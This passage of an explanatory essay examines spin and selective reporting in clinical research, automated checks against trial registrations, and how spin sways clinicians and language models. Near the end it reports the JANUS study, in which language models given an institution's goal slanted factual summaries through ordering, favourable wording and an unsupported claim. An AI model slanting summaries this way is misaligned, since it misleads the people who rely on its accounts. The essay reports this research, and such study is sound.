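The earlier team had reported F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90 with fine-tuned versions of BERT, but comparing the two sets of results is somewhat unfair to the newer method. The original 3,043 labelled pairs included 247 duplicates, which Ajdovec and colleagues removed. If copies of a pair end up in both the training and the test data, a model can get the test pair right by memorising it. BERT was also trained on far more examples than the 300 pairs Ajdovec and colleagues used to develop their system. Fine-tuning probably helps, but the size of its advantage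 is uncertain.

The models often failed on abbreviations and long descriptions, and they accepted partial reports as matches, such as "pain" where the plan was to measure both pain severity and the knee's range of motion. When Ajdovec and colleagues instructed them to reject partial reports, two of the four models improved, one got slightly worse, and the fourth, Llama, became so strict that it recognised only a third of the true matches. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger ones would probably do better. Ajdovec and colleagues also assumed that another program had already extracted the outcomes correctly.

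A registry makes the task easier because it lists main and secondary outcomes in separate fields. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used three OpenAI models to compare the original registrations of 150 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, with the latest versions, which include the results. Their system found 96 per cent of the removed outcomes and 98 per cent of the added ones. It found every outcome that had moved between main and secondary status, and wrongly reported such a move for fewer than 1 per cent of the others. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

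These figures are much better than those for pairs of outcomes from articles, but the models were larger and the documents were tidier. The system compared two versions of the same registry entry, so it would miss a switch that appears only in the published paper. Many of the changes it found were harmless because investigators had only filled in a missing detail.

Missing details in a registration also make switched outcomes hard to detect. Ying and colleagues checked 538 outcomes in original registrations, and human raters found 87 per cent of them incomplete. If velsomine's registration had listed only "sleep" as an outcome, the authors could have reported sleep time, sleep quality or the share of patients who slept seven hours, and no program could have proved that they had switched outcomes.

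*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares a paper with its registration. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or main outcome. The tool finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model decides whether they agree, differ or provide too little evidence to tell. The tool's report links each verdict to the passages it is based on.

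Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registered main outcome is the change in HbA1c over 24 weeks, but the paper reports the share of patients who end up below 7 per cent. The tool flags this difference, which matters because patients who start just above 7 per cent can get below it with a tiny improvement, so a weak drug may look effective. The tool also flags that the trial ended early, with 212 patients instead of 300, although the paper gives slow recruitment as the reason. An expert still has to decide which deviations are serious.

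The invented trial had also registered a secondary outcome, change in body weight, which the tool can't find in the paper. The tool reports insufficient evidence instead of an omission, because the result could be in a supplement. This is sensible, since a program that searches for passages can't easily tell whether a passage is absent or the search missed it. But omitted outcomes are among the things readers most want to know about, and the tool will often report them only as insufficient evidence.

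RegCheck has no formal accuracy figures yet. Cummins and colleagues report that in informal testing it caught real deviations, including some that members of their own team had missed. A proper test is difficult because researchers disagree about what a registration should specify and what counts as a deviation. Cummins's team therefore plans to measure whether the tool agrees with experts as closely as the experts agree with one another.

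*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) applies the same idea to whole fields. The system collects each paper with its registration, protocol and other related documents, and has rated 4,347 papers on eight aspects of quality, including selective reporting. For SPRINT, a trial of blood pressure targets, Kurate found that the investigators had submitted the registration on 20 September 2010, before the trial began on 1 October, and that the published main outcome matched the registered one. The dates matter because an outcome that somebody registers after seeing the results will match the paper.

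Vowels and Cummins tested how accurately Kurate extracts information from 60 trial documents. Its agreement with expert labels, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for protocols and 0.81 for published results. It got only 19 of 30 confidence intervals right, partly because many passages contained several numbers. Kurate also marked 64 per cent of the papers as having problems with selective reporting, but Vowels and Cummins haven't yet tested its quality ratings, so nobody knows how often experts would agree.

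The ratings also depend on whether a study's registration or protocol is available. Of the papers published before 2000, 4 per cent received one of the top three grades, compared with 71 per cent of those from 2020 to 2026. Research may have improved, but Vowels and Cummins note that registrations and protocols have also become more widely available. An old trial could get a poor grade because nobody can check it, even if its authors reported everything they had planned.

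### Which documents a program needs

Some kinds of spin are visible in the text, while others appear only when a program has something to compare it with:

| What the program should detect | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Hype, such as "excellent results" | the sentence, and sometimes knowledge of the field and the date |
| Equivalence claimed despite a wide interval, unjustified causal language, extrapolation to other patients | the claim and an accurate account of the study's methods and results |
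| Harms or disappointing outcomes missing from the abstract | the abstract and the full paper |
| A main outcome that the authors replaced, demoted or dropped | the original registration or protocol, with its date |
| Selective citation | other papers on the same subject |

A paper's text sometimes reveals a switched outcome. For example, the methods section may describe a wrist monitor that recorded sleep time, but the results never mention it. A program that reads the full paper could detect this mismatch, but authors can remove the evidence by leaving the monitor out of the methods too.

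Registrations exist mainly for clinical trials and, less often, for studies in fields such as psychology and economics. The machine learning papers used for RIGOURATE generally have no registered plan, so software can judge whether their claims fit the reported experiments but can't find out which experiments were left out. Converting a clinical paper into structured claims can also prevent software from comparing the paper with its registered plan. If the velsomine record contains the 0.6-point improvement but not the trial's registration number, a program that works only from the record has no direct way to find the plan.

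## Does neutral rewriting change what readers conclude?

Removing spin is useful only if spin influences readers and they reach better conclusions without it. Researchers have tested whether spin influences readers by presenting the same trial with and without it. Spin influenced clinicians slightly and language models much more. Whether readers reach better conclusions without spin is harder to settle, because the people who wrote the neutral versions changed more than the wording.

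### Clinicians reading about cancer trials

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues took published abstracts that had spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant. They wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians had written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or reviewed French national grants, and they didn't know what the study was testing.

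The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news report on the trial in The ASCO Post. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

This effect is small. The width of the interval implies that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points, so clinicians who read the same version differed from one another far more than the two group averages did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the spun version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 57 per cent of the time. Both averages were also well below the middle of the scale, so most of these readers were sceptical whichever version they read.

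Clinicians rated the trials as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin (4.5, against 5.1 without it), so some of them may have noticed a problem. But they were also more interested in reading the full paper when the abstract contained spin (5.1 against 4.3).

### What the rewriters put back

One of the rewritten abstracts was the breast cancer abstract that called treatment A "as effective as" comparator B. Yun and colleagues print both versions, and the main differences are these:

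| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression | A "as effective as" B | A "not more effective than" B |
| Time to treatment failure | absent | hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19); medians 4.6 and 3.3 months |
| Deaths | absent | 35.4% on A, 33.5% on B |
| Clinical benefit | 42.2% on A, 36.1% on B (P = .26) | absent |
| Median duration of response | 19.0 and 10.8 months | absent |
| Conclusion | A at least as effective, and an additional option for patients | A not more effective |

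Time to treatment failure usually means how long patients stay on a treatment before stopping it for any reason. Clinical benefit here means that the cancer shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks. Neither the deaths nor the time to treatment failure appears in the original abstract, so the rewriters must have taken them from another source, presumably the full paper. They had to keep each new version within 25 words of the original's length, which left little room for additions. Both results they cut leaned towards treatment A.

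The clinicians in the two groups therefore read different evidence as well as different wording, so we can't tell how much of the 0.71-point difference came from each. A filter that works only from the abstract could make the changes in the first and last rows of the table, but it could not add the number of deaths, because the abstract did not report it.

The same thing seems to have happened with a trial of cervical examinations. In the passages that Yun and colleagues print, the spun version reports that, among women with mildly abnormal test results, doctors found precancerous changes in 14.4 per cent with the new procedure and 11.4 per cent without it. The rewritten version gives the figures for everyone in the trial, 21.8 and 19.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

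### Later trials

Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, tried to isolate the effect of wording. They chose five abstracts of psychiatric trials with overstated conclusions and added the main results where the original had omitted them. Both groups of readers, 622 Japanese primary care physicians in total, received these results, and only the conclusion differed. Those who read the overstated conclusion rated the treatment just 0.07 points higher out of 10, with an interval of −0.28 to 0.42. They also rated the conclusion almost a point less valid, so the overstatement seems to have reduced the trial authors' credibility somewhat.

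This suggests that an overstated conclusion does little harm when the main result appears next to it. But some of the five conclusions were fairly mild. One cited "strong evidence" that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes, and its only positive claim was that the treatment might slightly improve sleep and mood.

In a more recent experiment, *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts*, van Hoesel and Bakker (2026) rewrote ten abstracts about behavioural treatments for depression. They sent 6,794 invitations, according to the preprint, and 190 clinicians and researchers took part. Readers of the spun versions rated the treatment 0.53 points more effective, with an interval of −0.01 to 1.07. The Bayes factor was 1.8, which means the data fit one of the two hypotheses (spin has an effect, or it has none) less than twice as well as the other. This is very weak evidence.

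In *A Brief Overview of Spin*, van Hoesel calls the evidence on readers mixed and counts this experiment among those that found no effect. The experiment is better described as inconclusive, because the cancer trial's result of 0.71 points is well inside its interval. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.6 points, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0. Shinohara and colleagues' estimate is about half a point below this average, but the interval for the difference just reaches zero. It is therefore plausible that missing results mislead people more than overstated conclusions do, but these trials don't establish it. A better test would give four groups different versions of the same abstracts, covering each combination of complete or missing results and spin or no spin.

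### Language models

Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts to 22 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several versions of Llama and some biomedical models. Asked the same question as the clinicians, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin. This is nearly five times the clinicians' difference, and all 22 models showed a larger difference than the clinicians did.

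The models could often recognise spin when asked about it directly. Their average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing, since half of the abstracts contained spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. But even the models with an accuracy above 0.80 were generally more susceptible to spin than the clinicians, so a model that can identify spin does not necessarily discount it when answering other questions.

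Some gap is appropriate, because the rewritten abstracts contain results that the originals omit. A careful reader who learns that slightly more patients died on treatment A should think a little less of it. The models also had to reply with only a number, which left them no room to compare the conclusion with the results first, as clinicians can do in their heads.

Yun and colleagues then tried three ways of reducing the gap. In the first two, they told the models whether each abstract contained spin, using either the correct label or each model's own earlier answer. In the third, they asked the models to look for spin and rate the treatment in the same reply. They also repeated the tests on 150 other pairs, in which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

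| Prompt | Gap, 30 pairs rewritten by people | Gap, 150 pairs rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the model's own spin label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate it, given the correct spin label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate it | 1.14 | reduced, but by less |

The last method worked best on the original pairs. In the cervical trial, for example, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the abstract with spin and from 3 to 2 for the one without. But every prompt that mentioned spin also told the models to be more sceptical of abstracts containing it. A model could therefore narrow the gap by marking down anything labelled as spin, without understanding what was wrong with it. One way to check would be to label a sound abstract as spin and see whether its rating fell as far.

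Simplifying the text did not remove the spin. Yun and colleagues had each model summarise the abstracts for a fifth grader (about age ten), and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Summaries of the spun versions scored higher by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The gap depended more on which model judged the summaries than on which wrote them. No children or other lay readers took part, so it isn't clear how much the summaries would mislead people.

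The test with 150 additional pairs is the closest of these to an automatic filter. The abstracts came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and earlier researchers had identified the spin in them. GPT-4o rewrote them under the same instructions as the human rewriters. The gap was 1.99 points, much smaller than for the human rewrites, and the models were also worse at telling the two versions apart, with an average accuracy of 0.60.

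Yun and colleagues think the effect was smaller because a model, GPT-4o, did the rewriting. It may have left some of the spin in place. It also seems to have worked from the abstracts alone. If so, it couldn't restore missing results as the human rewriters had. The spin in the original abstracts may also have been milder. Yun and colleagues corrected the formatting of GPT-4o's versions by hand, but not their content, and had no human ratings for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that automatic rewriting changes models' ratings, but not that the new ratings are more accurate.

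The 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be less susceptible. However, in some experiments on a related task, judging the quality of whole papers, wording still affected newer models' judgments.

### AI reviewers

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) describes several of these experiments. In one, Yang and colleagues revised the abstracts, discussions and contribution statements of more than 500 unpublished preprints but left the methods and results unchanged. The scores from AI reviewers went up.

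In another study, M. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 so that they sounded either more assertive or more cautious about their novelty. Five AI reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher than the originals and the cautious versions lower, though the size of the effect varied between reviewers.

The abstract's wording also affected AI reviewers' ratings when they read the full paper. Kaneko repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using the reviewers' scores as feedback and trying to keep the meaning the same. Ratings from three models rose, although the rest of each paper was unchanged. Ordinary authors would probably gain less, because Kaneko was deliberately searching for the wording that scored best. The physicians in Shinohara's study, by contrast, gave almost the same ratings whether or not the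 conclusion was overstated, but they were judging a treatment rather than a paper.

Kousha and Thelwall's own study covers far more papers but can't establish cause and effect. ChatGPT models scored 99,245 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. The articles came from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, which grades work from one to four stars. About 17.5 per cent of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases that signal novelty, such as "the first time" or "a novel approach". These abstracts scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average, depending on the broad subject area.

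Most of the advantage was in the scores for originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality and only 0.002 higher for rigour. This could be because the phrases themselves raised ChatGPT's scores or because the papers were more original. Expert scores could help to separate the two explanations, but the assessment's scores for individual articles had been deleted, so Kousha and Thelwall had to use departmental averages, which are weak evidence of whether a particular article was original. Compared with those averages, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably in 33 of 34 subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in 26.

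If cautious wording lowers a paper's score, a journal that neutralised only the papers flagged by a detector would put them at a disadvantage against those it missed. The journal would have to treat all submissions alike. It would also have to be careful about removing "the first study to", because the phrase may be true, and a reviewer judging originality needs to know that.

The names in a claim's provenance can influence AI reviewers too. Kousha and Thelwall cite an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution.

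### How neutral versions can mislead

A version without spin can also push readers too far the other way. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. In every version, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. The confidence interval was either 0.08 to 2.54 (p = 0.04) or −0.08 to 2.70 (p = 0.06), and each result came with or without spin. The 297 participants, mostly health students, rated their agreement with the statement "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median ratings were:

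| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

Spin had a large effect when the result narrowly missed statistical significance, though the spun version also added favourable results for women and for patients who took their medication as instructed. The column without spin is just as worrying, because the readers' median went from one end of the scale to the other between two rows with almost the same evidence. For someone who starts with no opinion about either drug, the first result makes it about 97 per cent likely that Naranex is at least slightly better, and the second about 98 per cent.

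The wording probably contributed to this. The version without spin stated that there was "no statistically significant difference", and at least three quarters of its readers chose 1. Many of them seem to have taken this to mean that the drugs were equally good. The phrase "not more effective than" in the rewritten breast cancer abstract is easy to misread in the same way. So part of the models' 3.38-point gap could come from neutral versions that sound too negative.

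Rewriting can also drop limits that the authors stated. Shinohara and colleagues wrote their conclusions in a fixed pattern, stating that intervention A "was not more effective than" control B and then naming the outcome and the patients. The hot flush trial tested 12 weeks of exercise in sedentary women who were late perimenopausal or postmenopausal. The authors' conclusion mentioned both the duration and the women's sedentary lifestyle. The rewritten conclusion mentions neither and refers only to postmenopausal women, so it leaves out the perimenopausal participants and extends the claim to active women, whom the trial didn't study. A reviewer could have called this spin if the authors had broadened the claim themselves.

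The original conclusion of a dementia trial recommended intervention A as a first choice unless the patient was mainly irritable or agitated, because control B worked better for those symptoms. The rewritten version states only that A was not more effective than B for neuropsychiatric symptoms in general. This corrects the overstatement, but it also removes a warning about the treatment the authors promoted that a doctor with an agitated patient would want to see.

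These conclusions left out details even though people wrote them and colleagues checked them. A language model that follows the same pattern across thousands of abstracts could easily leave out the same details, and nobody would check most of its conclusions. A better pattern would require the population, the duration, the estimate and its interval. For the back pain trial, it might produce "Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil after six months (95% CI −0.08 to 2.70)". Written this way, the results with p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 look nearly identical, as they should. However, none of the four groups in Jankowski and colleagues' experiment read a conclusion in this form.

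## What can authors still control when only their claims are recorded?

Suppose a filter works perfectly, so that every record in the database is accurate, includes its confidence interval and contains no promotional words. The database could still mislead its readers. The argument goes like this:

1. A filter works on what authors report.
2. Authors choose what to test, what to measure, what to compare it with and which results to report.
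3. They can make these choices to support a conclusion.
4. Every record can therefore be true and neutral while the set of records misleads.

No filter applied only to papers can recover what authors left out, but a project that also collects registrations or regulators' files can recover some of it.

Authors still control what they measure, which can matter more than how they describe it. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio (where 1 means no difference between the groups) ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Investigators could pick a definition to suit themselves, and a record of their result would be accurate whichever one they picked. The reanalysis didn't show that the original investigators had done this.

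Authors can also choose what to compare a drug with. If velsomine improves sleep ratings by 0.6 points over placebo and a cheap old sleeping pill improves them by 1.5, the manufacturer has a good reason to test velsomine only against placebo. A structured record with a field for the comparator makes this choice easy to see, but it can't include a comparison with the older pill if no trial made one.

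### Ten outcomes and a hundred trials

Suppose a drug does nothing, and its investigators measure ten independent outcomes. Each outcome has a 5 per cent chance of favouring the drug by luck. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So investigators who report only their best outcome would have a "finding" in about 40 per cent of trials. The figure is usually lower, because outcomes measured in the same patients tend to rise and fall together. The usual two-sided test also splits the 5 per cent between benefit and harm, which reduces the chance of an apparent benefit to 22 per cent (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

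Requiring a confidence interval doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting. With the usual tests, a 95% interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the result is significant at the 5% level. If a drug has no effect, the true difference is zero, so every interval selected for significance misses it. The 95% guarantee applies to all the intervals researchers calculate, but it doesn't hold for those they select because of the result.

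Selection also happens between trials. Suppose 100 trials test the useless drug, each with a single outcome, and 5 come out positive by luck. If journals publish all 5 but only 19 of the 95 null results, the database will contain 5 positive results in 24 trials, or 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all the trials run.

The two kinds of selection compound each other. If the investigators in all 100 trials of the ineffective drug measured ten outcomes and presented any that came out positive by chance as the main result, about 40 trials would look positive. If those 40 and a fifth of the other 60 were published, 40 of the 52 trials in the database, or 77 per cent, would be positive.

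### The regulator's files

Measuring this in real research requires access to unpublished trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has them for many drugs, because companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application, state in advance how they will analyse it, and submit the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials.

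The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 that the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive and only 3 were published as not positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials were therefore positive, or 94 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of all 74 trials in the FDA's judgement.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, measured as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. Every drug did better than placebo when they combined its trials, so the journals exaggerated a real effect. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an average of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from missing trials and the other 0.04 from authors' choice of which results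 to report. Rewording the articles would not have corrected either part of the exaggeration.

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the 74. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable, and their fates show how much a filter could have repaired:

| What happened to the trial | Trials | Could a filter that reads the article correct it? |
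|---|---|---|
| Nobody published it | 27 | No |
| The article omitted or switched outcomes, so that the trial looked positive | 10 | Rarely, without the original plan |
| The article reported the main result but put a favourable interpretation on it | 11 | Yes |
| The article stated plainly that the drug did no better than placebo | 4 | Nothing to correct |

A perfect filter would have raised the number of disappointing trials reported plainly from 4 to 15. That would still have been about a fifth of the 77 published trials, when the true share of disappointing trials was half.

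This isn't peculiar to antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions.

### Detecting missing trials from the published ones

Statisticians have tried to use published results to infer which results are missing. The best-known method is the funnel plot, which plots each trial's estimated effect against its precision. Small trials scatter widely around the true effect and large ones cluster close to it, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel will be thinner.

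Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, tried this on the published antidepressant trials, where the result can be checked against the FDA's data. None of the 12 drugs had a visibly lopsided funnel plot, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. A likely reason is that the missing trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153), so omitting them left no particular gap among the small trials.

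Trinquart and colleagues also tested two ways of correcting the published estimates. The regression model looks for a trend between effect and precision, and extends it to predict the result of an infinitely precise trial. The selection model assumes that less precise trials are less likely to get published, and gives the published ones of that kind more influence to compensate. These are the estimated effects for four of the drugs:

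| Drug | All trials (FDA) | Published trials | Regression model | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Sertraline | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The regression model eliminated fluoxetine's effect, even though journals had published every fluoxetine trial in the set. The selection model did better. Its estimate for escitalopram was almost exactly right, but its estimate for sertraline was still well above the FDA's figure, and it started from the researchers' guesses about how often trials get published. Without the FDA's data, nobody could have known which of these corrections to trust. Both models also need an effect size and a measure of its precision for each trial, so they can't work on a database of bare triples.

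### Registries and empty fields

A public registry is a more direct remedy, because it lists trials before anyone knows their results. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for most drug trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials without a positive result (47 per cent), compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. Journal articles inflated the average effect by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs.

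Registration probably helped get negative trials published. De Vries and colleagues found that all the unpublished negative trials had finished before 2004, while all 25 trials that finished later were published, including nine negative ones. But lawsuits and bad publicity had also put pressure on the companies, and the study covered only four drugs, a small sample.

Two of the newer trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show where a claim database could do better than a casual reader. Neither trial found a significant benefit. The only article about them pooled the two, handled dropouts differently from how the trials had planned, and reported a significant benefit in its abstract. The separate results didn't appear until the fifth page of the results section. A program that recorded every result in the full article would give those two the same prominence as the pooled one, but a program that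 read only the abstract would miss them.

Most databases start from papers, so a trial without a paper has no record. A better design would import each registration first and leave its result fields empty until someone reports the results. Velsomine's record would then list total sleep time as the planned main outcome, with no result. Readers could learn a lot from these gaps. Of the 23 unpublished older antidepressant trials, the FDA had judged 22 negative or questionable, so anyone with a list of them could have guessed nearly all their results.

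The guess would be less reliable elsewhere. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* examined 544 registered trials and found no results in any form for 162 of them, though some of those may never have finished. An empty field also leaves anyone combining trials without the number they need. Enforcement is weak too. According to Turner and colleagues' update, the US government has left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for unreported trials.

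### How often outcomes change

Even when a registered trial is published, its outcomes may have changed. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015. They compared each article with its pre-trial protocol or registration, and counted a change as correct reporting if the article disclosed it. The investigators had planned nearly 14 outcomes per trial, so the ten in the calculation above were realistic. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new. An extractor would record the new outcomes as ordinary findings.

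More recent audits have found similar problems. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 76 of 285 trials from gastroenterology and liver journals had a major discrepancy in a main outcome. In the malaria study, the main outcomes in 27 per cent of publications didn't match the registered ones at all. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found changes to the main outcome in 8 of 45 trials and to secondary outcomes in 30. It compared the articles with the final version of each registration, so it would have missed any outcome investigators had already changed in the registry.

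Each trial took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours to check, so tools such as RegCheck could save some of that work.

### Whose choice was it?

A changed outcome doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. The most common discrepancy in the gastroenterology audit was a different time of measurement, which can have an innocent explanation. But *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites one study in which 19 of 23 discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result, and another in which 54 of 82 did. If the changes were unrelated to the results, we would expect them to favour significance about as often as they worked against it. So the results probably influenced many of the changes, but we can't tell from these counts who was influenced or whether they were aware of it.

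Sometimes the journal decides what gets reported. Goldacre and colleagues sent letters of correction about 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published none, replied that it uses its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results. An outcome missing from a database may be one the authors wanted to include. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing antidepressant trials or journals had rejected them.

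Commercial motives don't fully explain publication bias either. Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, followed up 55 trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 of which had produced no publication. The researchers obtained unpublished data from investigators. The average effect of therapy compared with control conditions was 0.52 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones, and adding the unpublished studies lowered the estimate to 0.39. No drug company stood to gain from the higher figure, but researchers who believe in a therapy or need publications have other motives.

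Spin seems to be common whoever pays for the research. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, examined 66 allergy and immunology trials without a significant main result. They found spin in 13 of 27 industry-funded trials and 16 of 30 publicly funded ones, although these samples are too small to rule out a real difference. The most common type was claiming a benefit because a secondary outcome was significant. Neutral rewording would not remove this kind of spin, because it comes from the choice of what to claim.

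It is safer to conclude that the selection of results survives the rewriting than that intent does. The pattern of records can show that positive results are more likely to be recorded, but it seldom shows what a particular author wanted.

### Deciding before the results are known

If journals' preferences cause much of the selection, making journals decide earlier should change what they publish. Registered reports are based on this idea. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that the journal reviews a study's plan before anyone collects data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the article whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

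*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Of the registered reports, 44 per cent supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

The 96 per cent figure is hard to believe as an honest success rate. Researchers often aim to make a study large enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expect. If every study met that target and every hypothesis were true, only about 80 per cent of the results would be positive.

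However, the gap between 44 and 96 per cent may have more than one cause. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would lower the success rate without any change in bias. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced bias is a plausible factor. *Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons in psychology with smaller gaps, 64 against 79 per cent and 48 against 66 per cent. Those comparisons also included studies whose authors had registered a plan without any commitment from a journal, which may be why the gaps were smaller.

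The format of the source paper is therefore worth recording in a claim database. A null result from a registered report and a positive one from an ordinary paper were published under different rules, so readers should weigh them differently. But researchers who write a registered report still choose the question, the comparison and the outcomes. They may also add exploratory analyses after seeing the data, so each record should state whether the analysis was planned in advance.

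### Misleading with true statements

Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering." Suppose a doctor asks a sales representative whether velsomine helps patients sleep longer, and the representative replies that patients rated their sleep significantly better. The reply is true, and an extractor would store it unchanged. It misleads because it answers a different question, and the record doesn't include the one the doctor asked.

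It is difficult to distinguish paltering from habit in people, because nobody can observe the motive. Experimenters can, however, give a language model a motive and see what it does. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody has to make a decision, such as which health insurance to buy. Each scenario included three facts in favour of an option and three against. Twelve language-model set-ups summarised the facts twice, first under neutral instructions and then on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The researchers did not instruct the models to deceive.

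The models left out very little. When given a goal, they included 98.9 per cent of favourable facts and 98.5 per cent of unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3 and 99.6 per cent under neutral instructions. The goal had more effect on order and wording. Favourable facts came before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often. In all twelve set-ups, the models also described the facts more favourably, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

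Human readers noticed some of this. Two annotators compared the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary in each pair was written with the goal. They picked that summary as the more misleading one in 56 per cent of their judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14 per cent on the low-scoring pairs.

These results suggest that claim filters would remove some distortions but not all. Converting both summaries into tables of six facts would remove the order and the word "just", and the tables would be almost identical. But the same insurance summary also said that the plan's restriction on outside doctors kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. An extractor could record that claim in neutral language.

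But the test gave models little reason to leave facts out. A model with six facts can mention all of them in a few lines, and a missing one is easy to spot. A scientist with forty analyses and a 250-word abstract has to leave most of them out, and readers don't know what the other analyses were. The models also didn't choose what to measure, and none of the scenarios involved writing up a set of experiments. *JANUS* therefore shows how models slant a short list of given facts, but not how they would choose from a long one. Giving a model sixty facts and room for only six would better test the kind of selection that a claim filter can't undo.

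## Do claim databases carry the habits of a research field?

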